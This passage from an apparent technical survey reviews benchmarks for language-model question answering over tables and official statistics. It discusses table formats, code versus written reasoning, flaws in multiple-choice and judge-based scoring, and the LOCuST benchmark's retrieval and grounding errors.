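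Table format matters more for some models than for others. In *TQA-Bench*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared Markdown with CSV on 700 questions at each of four table lengths. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, scored 78.7% with Markdown and 73.0% with CSV on the shortest tables, but the difference was under one point on the longest. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 14 points lower with CSV at one length. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Markdown has an advantage because models saw more Markdown tables in training.

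The differences between Markdown and HTML are smaller. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications tables, HTML worked best for most models, but Markdown was nearly as accurate and needed 42% fewer tokens. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) found similar accuracy for the two formats on financial documents. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), 7 of 11 agents did slightly better with HTML than with Markdown on Treasury tables. According to *TABQAWORLD* (2026), JSON's repeated headings help with lookups but hurt calculations that run across rows in order, probably because they lengthen every row.

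The effect of format also depends on how the tables are structured. *LTEM* (2026) proposes an extended version of Markdown and reports 81.3% accuracy for it, against 80.8% for plain CSV, averaged over five models on a controlled test. On HiTab, a set of tables with nested headings, accuracy fell for every format and the ranking changed. A benchmark whose tables all have a single row of headings will therefore tend to understate how much serialization affects accuracy on a statistical office's tables.

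### Three ways to calculate

Once a model has found the figures, it can answer directly, write out the steps first (chain-of-thought), or write a program that other software runs (program-of-thought). Each method can fail on the question of which country has the most secondary pupils and what share it has.

To answer directly, the model must add three numbers and divide without writing anything down. This is easy with round figures, but when the table lists forty countries with figures such as 612,437, a model may well give a plausible but wrong answer such as 58%, and its output doesn't show what went wrong.

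A model that writes out its steps can record 600,000 + 300,000 = 900,000 and use that sum in the next line. It can still skip Corlan and get 66.7%, or miscopy a digit, and each extra row adds another chance of error.

Code makes the arithmetic exact, but it takes the cells literally. If the table ends with a row for the region's total, a program that adds up the column gets 2,000,000 and names "Region total" as the country with the most pupils. If Corlan's cell contains "n/a", a common way of converting the column to numbers leaves a blank there, which the sum skips without warning. SQL's SUM function also skips blanks, and the answer is again 66.7%. A model that writes the program without looking at the rows can't notice either problem, though both would be obvious to a person reading the table.

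Code usually helps ordinary models on clean tables. *TReB* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared written steps, code, and a mode that alternates between the two, in which the model sees the result of each piece of code before continuing. The table gives scores on calculation tasks for four of the models tested. QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

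| Model | Written steps | Code | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.8 | 77.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 80.1 | 76.1 | 86.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 73.3 | 75.4 |

All five general-purpose models did better with code than with written steps, by 8 to 14 points. The reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen mostly did worse with code, some by only a point or so and the smallest model by about 20. This may be partly because they already do arithmetic carefully in writing. In the code modes, the model also can't see the table's text and has to write code to read it, so these scores partly reflect programming skill that the written mode doesn't require.

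On Li and colleagues' hardest tasks, which take at least three steps of analysis, the strong models did clearly better when they alternated between written steps and code. QwQ-32B scored 45.1 with written steps alone, 54.8 with code alone and 64.9 when it alternated. Seeing an intermediate result and noticing an error in it, such as 2,000,000 where it should be 1,000,000, seems to help about as much as exact arithmetic.

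These results, however, come from tidy data. Li and colleagues kept only tables with one row of headings, and when generating questions by rule they left out tables with missing values or rows labelled "total". Multi-row headings, missing values and total rows all break the programs described above.

### TQA-Bench and refilled templates

Qiu and colleagues studied how model performance changes as tables get longer. They used ten databases with two to six linked tables each. Seven came from BIRD (without its error-prone questions), two from the US government's open data site and one, on biodiversity, from the World Bank. Many of the tables have over 100,000 rows, too many to fit in a prompt, so the researchers cut them down.

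Sampling rows at random would break the links between tables, since a flight might refer to an airport that had been removed. The sampling program starts with the tables that no other table refers to, such as the list of flights, and takes some of their rows. It then keeps only the airports that those flights mention. It adjusts the number of rows until the text has the desired length. The four versions are labelled 8K, 16K, 32K and 64K tokens, but the tables fill only about half to three quarters of the labelled length, leaving room for the question and answer.

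The questions come from 140 templates, each with a short Python program that calculates the answer. One template asks how many airlines land at a given airport. Filling in a different airport, or using a different sample of rows, produces a new question with a new answer. Qiu and colleagues call this symbolic extension, and it yields 56,000 questions. The main tests used 700 of them at each length.

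Refilling protects well against memorized answers when a question involves a calculation, since the total delay over a random sample of flights isn't published anywhere. It is less effective for lookups, such as a question asking for the name of air carrier 20398, which is Envoy Air in the full public data and in any sample. Qiu and colleagues show that refilling gives steadier scores, but not how much memorization it removes, since they didn't compare the refilled questions with a fixed set that models might have seen.

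GPT-4o had the best overall score at every length. Its results on the shortest and longest tables, in percent, differ a great deal between tasks:

| Task | 8K | 64K |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 92.0 | 90.6 |
| Finding the top item | 88.0 | 85.4 |
| Difference between two values | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Average | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Count | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| Sum | 76.0 | 32.6 |
| Correlation | 48.5 | 47.8 |
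| All tasks | 78.7 | 63.4 |

GPT-4o found a single value almost as accurately when the table had eight times as many rows. It became less accurate at combining many values, which it had to do in writing, without running code. The drop from 78.7% to 63.4% on these questions mostly reflects difficulty carrying out the calculation over many rows. It is weak evidence about planning, because the template, and therefore the plan, is the same at both lengths.

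### What multiple choice lets through

Qiu and colleagues' questions all have four options, so guessing gives 25%. For numerical questions, they made the three wrong options by multiplying the right answer by 0.25, 2 and 3. If the question were Arvia's share, the options would be 15%, 60%, 120% and 180%, and the last two are impossible. A model that left out Corlan and calculated 66.7% would choose 60%, the nearest option, and be marked correct. Any estimate between about 0.63 and 1.5 times the true value is closest to the correct option. This may help explain why models did better on averages than on sums, since part of a column is often enough to estimate its average.

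The correct answer can also be identified from the options alone, because it is always the second closest to zero (unless it is zero itself). A program that followed this rule on the five numerical tasks and guessed on the other two would score (5 × 100 + 2 × 25) / 7, or about 79%, the same as GPT-4o's best score. GPT-4o evidently wasn't using the rule, or it would have done better on sums, but a developer who trained a model on such questions could easily teach it the pattern by accident.

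Multiple choice can also produce scores that are too low. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the test, scored 3% on correlations at the shortest length, far below chance. Qiu and colleagues found in its output long analyses that ran past the length limit before reaching a choice. Across all tasks, the model did slightly worse than one a fifth of its size.

### Scoring free answers with another model

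In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), from the TRL Lab in Amsterdam, reused Qiu and colleagues' templates, reworded the unclear ones and asked for free-form answers instead of providing options. Free-form answers are harder to score because a model may write a paragraph where the answer key has a single number.

One approach is to measure how similar the model's answer is to the reference answer. SacreBLEU counts the word sequences they share, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of their meaning. Neither works well here, because right and wrong answers can share most of their words, and the one number that matters barely affects the score. In one example from Wolff and Hulsebos, the answer is 1,375, the population of a Canadian city. A correct answer in a full sentence got a BERTScore of 0.83, and an answer with the invented figure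 45,000 got 0.81. For a question about the German football team, founded in 1908, a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one on both measures.

Exact match has the opposite fault. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compares models' answers to WikiTableQuestions with the answer key. Google's Gemini often wrapped its answers in sentences, and only 49% of its answers matched the key as text or as a number, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B. Looser matching raised the figures to 65% and 69%, so most of the gap of about 17 points came from how the two models phrased their answers.

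Wolff and Hulsebos instead used a method called LLM-as-a-judge, in which a second language model, Qwen2.5-32B, read the question, the first model's answer and the answer key, and classified the answer as correct or incorrect. To test the judge on answers known to be right or wrong, they gave a model 350 lookup questions, each with only the row that contained the answer. For half of the questions, they first replaced the correct value with another from the same column, so that the model would write a fluent but false answer. People then checked the results. The judge accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and 0.8% of the wrong ones.

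If a model's true accuracy is a, such a judge will report

0.958a + 0.008(1 − a).

Errors of this size would make a true accuracy of 50% show up as 48% and leave 10% at 10%, so they can't explain low scores. But the wrong answers in the check were random values from the column, which are usually far from the correct answer. The check doesn't cover the closer comparisons that the judge had to make when the researchers later used it for averages and correlations, such as whether 59.99 matches 60 or 0.41 matches 0.4.

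A judge can even reject answers that are identical to the key. In one setting on RUST-BENCH, Abhyankar and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini scored 37.9% by exact match and 36.7% by judge, so the judge must have rejected at least 1.2% of all answers despite an exact match.

### How table size changes free answers

Scores fell sharply when models had no options to choose from. In Qiu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50% on averages and 59% on differences at the 8K length. Without options, Wolff and Hulsebos report 8% and 6%. Guessing accounts for some of the drop, since a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 50% with four options. A rough estimate can also be enough to pick the right option, which accounts for some more. The prompt may have hurt too, since it still included the instruction to "evaluate each option".

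Wolff and Hulsebos tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows results for two of the five models, in percent.

| Model and task | 1K | 2K | 4K | 6K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, lookup | 41.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, sum | 54.5 | 37.8 | 35.9 | 16.1 | 14.8 |
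| Llama 3.1 8B, lookup | 43.4 | 76.4 | 49.8 | 21.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sum | 52.0 | 41.2 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The researchers describe GPT-4o-mini as steady across table sizes for most tasks. That holds for lookups from 2K upwards, but its accuracy on sums fell by almost three quarters. This is the same pattern as GPT-4o's in the multiple-choice test, but on much smaller tables.

The open models' lookup scores are harder to believe. Llama 3.1 8B found the right value 86% of the time at the 8K length when it had four options, and 74% of the time at 64K. Guessing among four options can't raise 12.5% to 86%. All four open models dropped steeply between 2K and 6K while GPT-4o-mini did not, as one would expect if the software running the open models had cut off long inputs. Nearly every model also did better on lookups at 2K than at 1K, which is odd. Until someone reruns the test, the open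 models' scores on the larger tables are weak evidence about reasoning.

### Missing values, duplicates and shuffled columns

Wolff and Hulsebos then tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on tables altered in three ways. They deleted one of the cells needed for the answer, inserted copies of existing rows, or changed the order of the columns. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after these changes.

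| Change | Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value (4K) | Lookup | 50 → 47 | 29 → 43 |
| | Sum | 16 → 8 | 13 → 16 |
| | Average | 17 → 11 | 11 → 19 |
| Duplicate rows (2K) | Sum | 41 → 20 | 30 → 31 |
| | Average | 36 → 17 | 36 → 20 |
| Shuffled columns (2K) | Top item | 50 → 46 | 42 → 34 |
| | Sum | 41 → 30 | 30 → 28 |
| | Average | 36 → 28 | 36 → 32 |

(The row for the top item appears in their paper as "entity lookup", but its starting values match their full results for top selection.)

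Duplicate rows did the clearest damage. If a model adds up every row, a second copy of Belmar's row raises the region's total to 1,300,000 and lowers Arvia's share to 46%. The models pointed out duplicates in only 6% to 27% of their answers, compared with 44% to 60% for missing values, perhaps because a gap is visible in its own row, while finding a duplicate requires comparing two distant rows.

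Results for missing values are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose on all three tasks. For lookups, the researchers suggest that the model refused to answer when the value was gone, which the judge counted as correct. For calculations, they in effect set the missing value to zero when computing the new reference answer. This gives the same result for Arvia's share as leaving Corlan out, but a different one for averages. Counting Corlan as zero gives an average of 300,000 pupils per country, while leaving it out gives 450,000. Most statistical software leaves missing values out, so a model that does the same can be marked wrong.

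Changing the order of a table's columns doesn't change its meaning, so it shouldn't affect a model's answers. The researchers call the effect small in most cases. Judging by their percentages, each task had about 200 questions, so chance could produce most of the drops of 2 to 8 points, though all six go in the same direction. Llama's 11-point drop on sums is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the model relied partly on the columns' position rather than their headings.

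Developers have since replaced all of the models tested on these two benchmarks. The effect sizes are out of date, but researchers can run the same tests on newer models.

### Long tables with text in their cells

Abhyankar and colleagues built RUST-BENCH from records of US National Science Foundation grants and basketball games. The benchmark has 2,031 tables and 7,966 questions, and each table mixes ordinary columns with a column of prose. In one example, a table lists each game's day and city next to a written summary. The question is how many days after Monday the Celtics played in New York. The model has to filter the city column, read the summaries to find the Celtics' game, go back to the day column and count from Monday to Wednesday.

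Some questions came from 75 SQL templates, and a language model wrote others after reading one row or a few related rows. Eight graduate students reviewed them all. The students and three experts discarded about 30% of the questions based on several rows, but about 7% of the template questions. Language models are evidently not very reliable at writing multi-hop questions. About 500 questions have no answer in the table, and SPARTA's method excludes such questions.

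The table shows exact-match scores on the grant records, in percent.

| Model | Direct answer | Written steps | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.6 | 44.4 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 44.2 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.7 | 47.3 | 18.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 48.3 | 52.6 | 29.8 |

Here code came last for every model, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found for ordinary models on clean tables. A program can select the rows for New York in one line, but it can't easily determine from a paragraph whether the Celtics played or were only mentioned. Two methods built around SQL scored even lower, at 15.3% and 13.6% using GPT-4o-mini. The best specialized method, TableMaster, reached 42.3%, no better than asking the same model to write out its steps.

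Abhyankar and colleagues confirmed that form matters with an experiment on 100 of the basketball tables. They made two versions of each table with the same contents, one with the facts from the summaries moved into columns and one with everything written as sentences. Code did better on the version with columns for every model except Llama, which did about equally well on both, and written steps did better on the version in prose. The same steps are easier when all the facts are in one form, so the number of steps is often not the reason a model fails on the original mixed table.

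Which model is best depends on the scoring. QwQ-32B ranks first when a judge grades the answers, with 54.1% on grants and 55.7% on basketball. By exact match, Mistral Small 3.2 beats it by 52.6% to 48.1% on grants and 51.5% to 46.1% on basketball, although the researchers name QwQ as the leader on every measure. Replacing exact match with the judge raises QwQ's basketball score by almost 10 points and Mistral's by 0.2, so the order of the top two depends on how closely their wording follows the answer key.

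Accuracy also depends on table length, but less simply than the researchers suggest. It fell as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, especially beyond 35,000 to 50,000, although the models can accept 128,000 or more. Yet the grant tables are about 75% longer than the basketball tables, and all four models in the table above scored slightly higher on the grant tables when they wrote out their steps. Accuracy must also depend on what a question asks the model to do with the rows.

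Newer models have replaced all of these and would no doubt score higher. The experiment with three versions of the same tables should stay useful for longer than the scores.

### Irregular tables

Spreadsheets from companies and public bodies often have nested headings, merged cells and several sheets. *ReasonTabQA* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,932 such tables in Chinese and English, some from national statistical offices, and 5,523 questions written with the help of GPT-4o. Models answer by writing Python code. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest of the 29 models, with 67.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 66.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 59.5%. The developers of these three models have since released stronger ones.

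Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 91.3% on WikiTableQuestions, where tables are small and regular. Pan and colleagues attribute lower scores on industrial tables to the complexity of those tables, but their own breakdown only partly supports this. The model scored 62.2% on the tables they class as complex and 70.2% on the simple ones, so irregular structure accounts for about 8 points. The remaining 21-point gap between the simple tables and WikiTableQuestions must have another cause.

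Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning switched off, on worked examples from their benchmark, ReasonTabQA. Its score on that benchmark rose from 41.0% to 53.4%, but its scores on four other table benchmarks rose by only one to two points. The small gains elsewhere suggest that the model probably learned how ReasonTabQA's files are laid out, what its questions tend to mean and what form the answers should take, rather than mainly learning to reason about tables. Training the same model by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, carried over better, adding about 9 points on WikiTableQuestions.

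## Querying a statistical office's catalogue

Statistics Netherlands publishes over a billion values in more than 4,000 tables, and its own studies found that users struggle to find the right table, according to *Constrained LLM-Based Query Generation for Question Answering on Official Statistics* (Kouwenhoven, Lageweg and Kruit, 2024). Wording is part of the problem, since someone who wants to know how many buildings Amsterdam has needs a table about the "stock of immovable properties".

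Lageweg and colleagues built their benchmark, LOCuST (November 2026), around this difficulty. It has 1,299 English and 1,260 Dutch questions over 2,241 tables. As with SPARTA, a program generated the queries. GPT-4.1 then drafted a question for each query, and four experts from the office corrected the wording. The tables have 32 to 35 columns on average, and the widest has more than 1,200. The 308 English and 299 Dutch test questions come from six subjects, including education and energy, that don't occur in the training questions.

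The metadata explaining the tables' codes form a graph, a network of linked facts. The graph contains labels, definitions and hierarchies, such as which province a municipality belongs to, and gives a standard unit for about 81% of the English measures. The benchmark's software uses the graph to reject queries that combine incompatible units, for instance by adding a weight to a sum of money. Matching the words of a question to the right codes is called grounding, and the English tables alone have 32,737 dimension codes to choose from.

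Models rely heavily on meaningful names. When *SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) shortened names in the BIRD benchmark, for example from WaterTemperature to WtTp, the accuracy of text-to-SQL systems fell by up to 17%. The codes in LOCuST give even fewer clues to what they mean.

### From a question about small schools to a number

One LOCuST question asks for the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. A system must first pick table 03753eng from 1,030 English tables, then match each part of the question to the contents of that table.

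| Words in the question | Column | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| students | EnrolledPupilsStudents_2 | (a measure) | Number of enrolled pupils |
| primary schools | EducationType | A025280 | Primary schools |
| small | Schoolsize | A041906 | Fewer than 101 pupils |
| Roman Catholic | IdeologicalBasis | A041917 | Roman Catholic |
| 2003 and 2004 | Periods | 2003SJ00, 2004SJ00 | School years starting in 2003 and 2004 |

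Slightly shortened, the reference query is:

```
SELECT AVG(EnrolledPupilsStudents_2)
FROM "03753eng"
WHERE EducationType = 'A025280'
  AND Schoolsize = 'A041906'
  AND IdeologicalBasis = 'A041917'
  AND Periods IN ('2003SJ00', '2004SJ00')
```

The result is 13,755. The SQL is easy and the arithmetic is an average of two numbers, so nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the table and the codes.

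The question is also less clear than the query. The 13,755 is the total number of pupils in all such schools, averaged over two years, but many readers would take the question to mean pupils per school. The published table, Statistics Netherlands' *School size by type of education and ideological basis*, allows that reading because it also gives the number of schools. In 2022/23, for example, the 1,176 primary schools of all denominations with fewer than 101 pupils had 81,376 pupils in total, or about 69 per school. A model that divided pupils by schools would get a sensible answer below 101 and score zero. "Small" could also include the next size class, 101 to 201 pupils. The figures themselves do not change, because the benchmark uses fixed copies of the tables and so avoids the revisions that complicate questions about Treasury documents.

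### Three tasks and eight question types

LOCuST splits the work into three tasks. In table retrieval, a system ranks the tables by how likely they are to be needed. In query generation, the model receives the correct tables and their metadata and writes the SQL. The end-to-end task combines the two, so a model may be working with the wrong tables. Comparing the last two tasks shows how much of the difficulty comes from finding the tables.

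There are eight types of question. The table illustrates them with the invented region of Arvia, Belmar and Corlan, and gives four models' average end-to-end score on each type in English. The score is observation F1, explained below.

| Type | Example | Test questions | Observation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Pupils in Arvia | 83 | 0.66 |
| Sum | Pupils in the whole region | 31 | 0.53 |
| Average | Average number of pupils per country | 30 | 0.71 |
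| Minimum | Smallest number of pupils in any country | 33 | 0.53 |
| Maximum | Largest number of pupils in any country | 31 | 0.44 |
| Join | Arvia's pupils and teachers, from two tables | 63 | 0.41 |
| Proportion | Arvia's share of the region's pupils | 20 | 0.42 |
| Aggregation over a join | Arvia's average over two years, from a table for each year | 19 | 0.51 |

None of these types involves a chain of lookups in which one figure determines what to look up next, so the question about teachers in the country with the most pupils wouldn't fit any of them. The dependent steps come earlier, because a system must find the right table before it can choose the right code. A low score on LOCuST is therefore weak evidence that a model can't plan a long calculation.

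### Scoring the result or the selection

Execution accuracy is the usual measure for text-to-SQL. The scoring program runs the model's query and the reference query and compares their outputs. For N questions,

execution accuracy = (number of questions with equal outputs) / N.

Lageweg and colleagues report three measures, all based on what the query returns. The first ignores the order of the rows. A lenient version disregards column names and layout and compares only the values in the cells, and a numeric F1 compares only the numbers.

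Observation F1, which they introduced with LOCuST, depends instead on which data the query selects. Let M be the set of measures in the reference query and D its set of dimension codes, and let M′ and D′ be the same sets for the model's query. Then

P = (|M ∩ M′| + |D ∩ D′|) / (|M′| + |D′|)

R = (|M ∩ M′| + |D ∩ D′|) / (|M| + |D|),

where |M ∩ M′| is the number of measures that the two queries have in common. Observation F1 combines this precision and recall in the usual way, except that it is zero if the queries have no measure in common.

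The reference query for the school question has one measure and five codes, six parts in all. The table shows how some possible queries would score.

| The model's query | P | R | Observation F1 | Right number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same selection as the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Schools with 101 to 201 pupils | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 | No |
| No condition on ideological basis | 1 | 5/6 | 0.91 | No |
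| Number of schools instead of pupils | | | 0 | No |
| Sum instead of average | 1 | 1 | 1 | No (27,510) |

Three of the four wrong queries score above 0.8. The query without a condition on ideological basis is particularly bad because the column includes a "Total" category, so the average would mix the figures for all schools with those for each denomination. The query that takes the sum returns twice the correct answer but gets a perfect score, since observation F1 does not take aggregation into account.

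Long lists of codes make the score even more lenient. If a query includes a column without filtering it, every code in that column counts as a separate part. Suppose a question asks for one figure for each of the twelve Dutch provinces in a given year. A model that picks the wrong year gets 13 of 14 parts right and scores 0.93, although all twelve figures are wrong.

### Finding the table

Lageweg and colleagues tested keyword search and ColBERTv2, a small retrieval model that they trained on the benchmark's training questions. ColBERTv2 compares learned representations of words, so it can match different terms for the same thing. The table shows recall at five, the average share of the needed tables that appeared among the first five results.

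| Search method | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Keyword search is harder because everyday language doesn't match the office's jargon and because some tables are nearly identical. Some regional statistics have a separate table for each year, with descriptions that differ in little more than the date. In an earlier study of the 500 most consulted tables, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that keyword search put the right table in the top five 74% of the time, and a version of ColBERT did so 88% of the time. The whole catalogue therefore seems much harder to search than its popular part, although their study used different questions and looked for only one table per question.

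In the end-to-end test, the models received the five tables that ColBERTv2 ranked highest. For 35% of the English questions, at least one necessary table was missing, so no model could write the reference query, however well it reasoned.

### Scores with and without the right tables

The four models were GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen 3.8-27B and Llama 4 Maverick, which dates from April 2025. These are their English results.

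| Model | Observation F1, tables given | Observation F1, end to end | Lenient execution accuracy, tables given | Lenient execution accuracy, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Search errors could account for GPT-6's entire drop in observation F1 in English. Its score when given the tables (0.87) multiplied by the retriever's recall (0.71) is about 0.62, which matches its end-to-end score. In Dutch, the same calculation predicts 0.51, but GPT-6 scored 0.62 end to end, down from 0.84 when given the tables. One possible reason is that 40% of Dutch measures appear in more than one table, compared with 21% of English ones, so a query on the wrong table can more easily earn partial credit.

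The models' average falls most on join questions, from 0.82 to 0.41. Only 27% of the join queries that could run used the correct tables. If the retriever found each of two tables 71% of the time, independently, it would find both about half the time. Either it does worse than that on join questions or the models don't always use the tables they receive. The second does happen, since models sometimes answered from just one table even when given the right ones.

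The score of 0.51 for questions that aggregate over a join makes them look easier than they are. The two tables contain the same measure, so a query on just one of them still selects most of the expected parts. The models selected exactly the right data for only 9% of these questions, and none of their answers was fully correct. Proportion questions are hard even with the right table. Three quarters of the queries that ran used it, and the average score was only 0.63 when the models were given the tables.

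### Why 0.10 does not mean nine wrong answers in ten

GPT-6's strict execution accuracy in English is 0.10 whether or not the tables are supplied, but its numeric F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.52 without them. Having the right table clearly matters, so strict execution accuracy must mostly reflect something other than access to that table.

The main issue is which columns the query returns. One question asks how much electricity the culture, sports and recreation sector in the town of Amstelveen received in 2010. GPT-6 returned only the correct figure. The expected output also has columns for the region, period and sector. Even the lenient match fails without those cells, although a person who asked this question would be happy with the single number.

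With the right tables supplied, between 17% and 53% of the questions, depending on the run, had a query that selected and returned exactly the expected observations and values but failed the lenient match. Adding these to the 6–16% that passed, the model answered between 59% and 69% of the questions correctly in the run with the most such cases, and between 23% and 33% in the run with the fewest. These results are still modest for questions with such simple arithmetic, but they are several times higher than the headline figures.

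An experiment with the output format supports this explanation. Lageweg and colleagues asked the models for pivoted tables, which put the dimension labels in the column headings, where the lenient match ignores them. GPT-6's lenient execution accuracy in English rose from 0.10 to 0.38, even though the models selected nearly the same data and the more complicated SQL required for pivoting caused more of their queries to fail to run.

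In December 2025, Lageweg and colleagues reported preliminary scores for GPT-4.1 of 0.59 for execution accuracy and 0.64 for observation F1, on a version of the benchmark then called LoTuS. GPT-6's end-to-end observation F1 in English is almost the same, but its execution accuracy is about a sixth as high. It would be odd for a much newer model to select data about as well but return wrong results so much more often. Lageweg and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the questions may have changed too, but a stricter expected output seems the likeliest cause.

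Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, that implementations of execution accuracy differ in how they treat columns, row order and empty results. Their software can accept extra or missing columns and compare a query with several reference queries. Malekpour and colleagues propose giving partial credit based on precision and recall over the returned rows.

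Observation F1 is the better guide to grounding on LOCuST, but the answers still need to be checked. Of the queries that ran and selected exactly the right observations, only 76% also returned exactly the right numbers. The rest had errors that F1 doesn't measure, such as a wrong aggregation. GPT-6 has an F1 of 0.87, but across both languages it selected exactly the right observations for 70% of the questions, and Llama 4 did so for 31%.

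### Wrong codes

The most common mistakes are in the dimension codes. When the models were given the tables, 18–23% of English queries lacked an expected code, depending on the model, as did 27–35% of Dutch queries. In most of these cases the model filtered on a wrong code, such as the wrong size class for "small" schools, rather than leaving out the condition. Wrong or missing measures were less common, at 3–16%.

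The models also tend to fail on the same questions. All four chose wrong dimension codes on 45 of the 307 English questions they all answered, and on 79 of the 294 Dutch ones. Given their individual error rates, the English figure would be about 11 at most if their mistakes were independent. Lageweg and colleagues conclude that grounding is the bottleneck, and that it depends more on the question and its tables than on the model.

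That is plausible, but ambiguous questions would produce the same pattern. Four good models might all interpret "small" one way while the person who wrote the answer key interpreted it another way. The experts checked every question, and an audit with an AI tool flagged doubtful ones for them to review, but the question about average school sizes shows that some ambiguity remained. Having several statisticians answer the 45 questions that the models all failed, without seeing the key, would help determine how many of the failures were the models' errors.

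### Whether a second attempt would help

All these scores come from a fixed procedure. ColBERTv2 picks the tables and adds relevance scores to the metadata, and the model gets one prompt with instructions and two worked examples. The model can't run its query, correct it after seeing the result, or search for another table. The scores therefore don't show what the same models could do as agents. The project's web page, *Text-to-SQL over Real-World Statistical Data*, lists such correction loops among the open questions.

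Error messages alone would not help much, because a query with a wrong but valid code runs without an error. When the models had the right tables, only 158 of 2,431 queries across both languages failed to run, usually because the query used a column that wasn't available at that point. For GPT-6 in English, the failure rate was 1%.

Looking at the data could help more. *Agentic Jackal* (2026) reviews earlier text-to-SQL systems and finds that having a model reread its query adds only 1 to 3 percentage points, while systems that run the query and react to the result gain substantially more. *APEX-SQL* (2026) describes an agent that explores the stored values to work out what obscure columns mean. The agent scored 53.0% on Spider 2.0-Snow, though the faults that Jin, Zhu and colleagues found in that benchmark make the figure hard to interpret.

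Agents still have to recognize the relevant information when they see it. In *EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark of business databases with long accompanying documents, agents did best overall, but the highest average with the full documents was 15.9%. Models did better with a short extract containing the knowledge they needed. On LOCuST, an agent would probably gain most from searching again, since the fixed retriever misses a necessary table for about a third of the English questions. More searching may not help it choose between two size classes that both seem to fit "small".

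### Swiss databases and Canadian users

*StatBot.Swiss* (Nooralahzadeh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark for official statistics, has 455 questions over 35 Swiss databases, 22 in German and 13 in English. The model was given the right database for each question, so it didn't have to search for it. Each database contained one table of statistics and one of places.

GPT-3.5, a model from the first generation of ChatGPT, had a strict execution accuracy of 13.5% without examples and 41.7% with five. The examples came from the same database and resembled the question, so they showed the model which columns to use and what the output should look like. Much of the improvement may have come from learning these conventions rather than from better reasoning.

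Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added two looser scores to handle the column problem. One of their questions asks which canton (a Swiss state) earned the most from tourism in 2016, and the answer key contains only the canton's name. The strict score counts an answer as wrong if it also gives the amount. The soft score counts any output that contains the expected one as correct, and the partial score also counts an output that is contained in the expected one. GPT-3.5 reached 50.1% on the partial score.

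This approach would accept many of the LOCuST answers that lack only label columns, but it can be too lenient. Taken literally, the partial score accepts an empty result, because every set contains the empty set, and the soft score accepts a query that returns the whole table. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that both scores tend to be too generous, and expect the true figure to lie between them and the strict score.

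Experts wrote or edited the questions in both benchmarks with the data at hand, but real users ask vaguer questions. *The StatCan Dialogue Dataset* (Lu, Reddy and de Vries, 2023) collects English and French live chats from Statistics Canada's website between 2019 and 2021, in which staff helped visitors find a table among more than 5,000. One visitor wanted quarterly GDP growth, housing starts in British Columbia and the price of oil. The staff member had to ask what "housing starts" meant, and later whether the oil prices should cover all of Canada.

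The model has to predict which table the staff member will link to next. The best English system that Lu and colleagues tested ranked the correct table first 15.7% of the time and in the top twenty 56.3% of the time. Recall dropped by 13% to 28% on conversations from the last six months, partly because many of the tables linked to in those months weren't in the training data. These systems are now old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

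The answer key has a weakness that would also affect tests of current models. For the visitor who asked about housing starts, it lists the building permits table that the staff member offered as a substitute, so a system that found an actual table of housing starts would get no credit.

LOCuST's questions have little of this vagueness. The experts noticed that the machine-written English questions spelled out every detail of the answer, which real users wouldn't do. The test set also has no unanswerable questions, such as ones about missing data. Someone who asks a statistical office how many pupils there are might not mention a year, a region or a type of school. The earlier system that Kouwenhoven and colleagues built for Statistics Netherlands fills such gaps with the latest period, the largest area and the total over all categories. If no default applies, it prompts the user for clarification.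 This is often the right response, but a model that replied to a LOCuST question with a request to define "small" would score zero.

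## Separating retrieval from reasoning

On LOCuST, GPT-6 did much worse once it had to work from search results. Any benchmark that includes a search invites the same objection:

1. A model can calculate the right answer only if it has the right figures.
2. Most wrong answers come from not having them, because the search missed the page or the software misread it.
3. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons badly.

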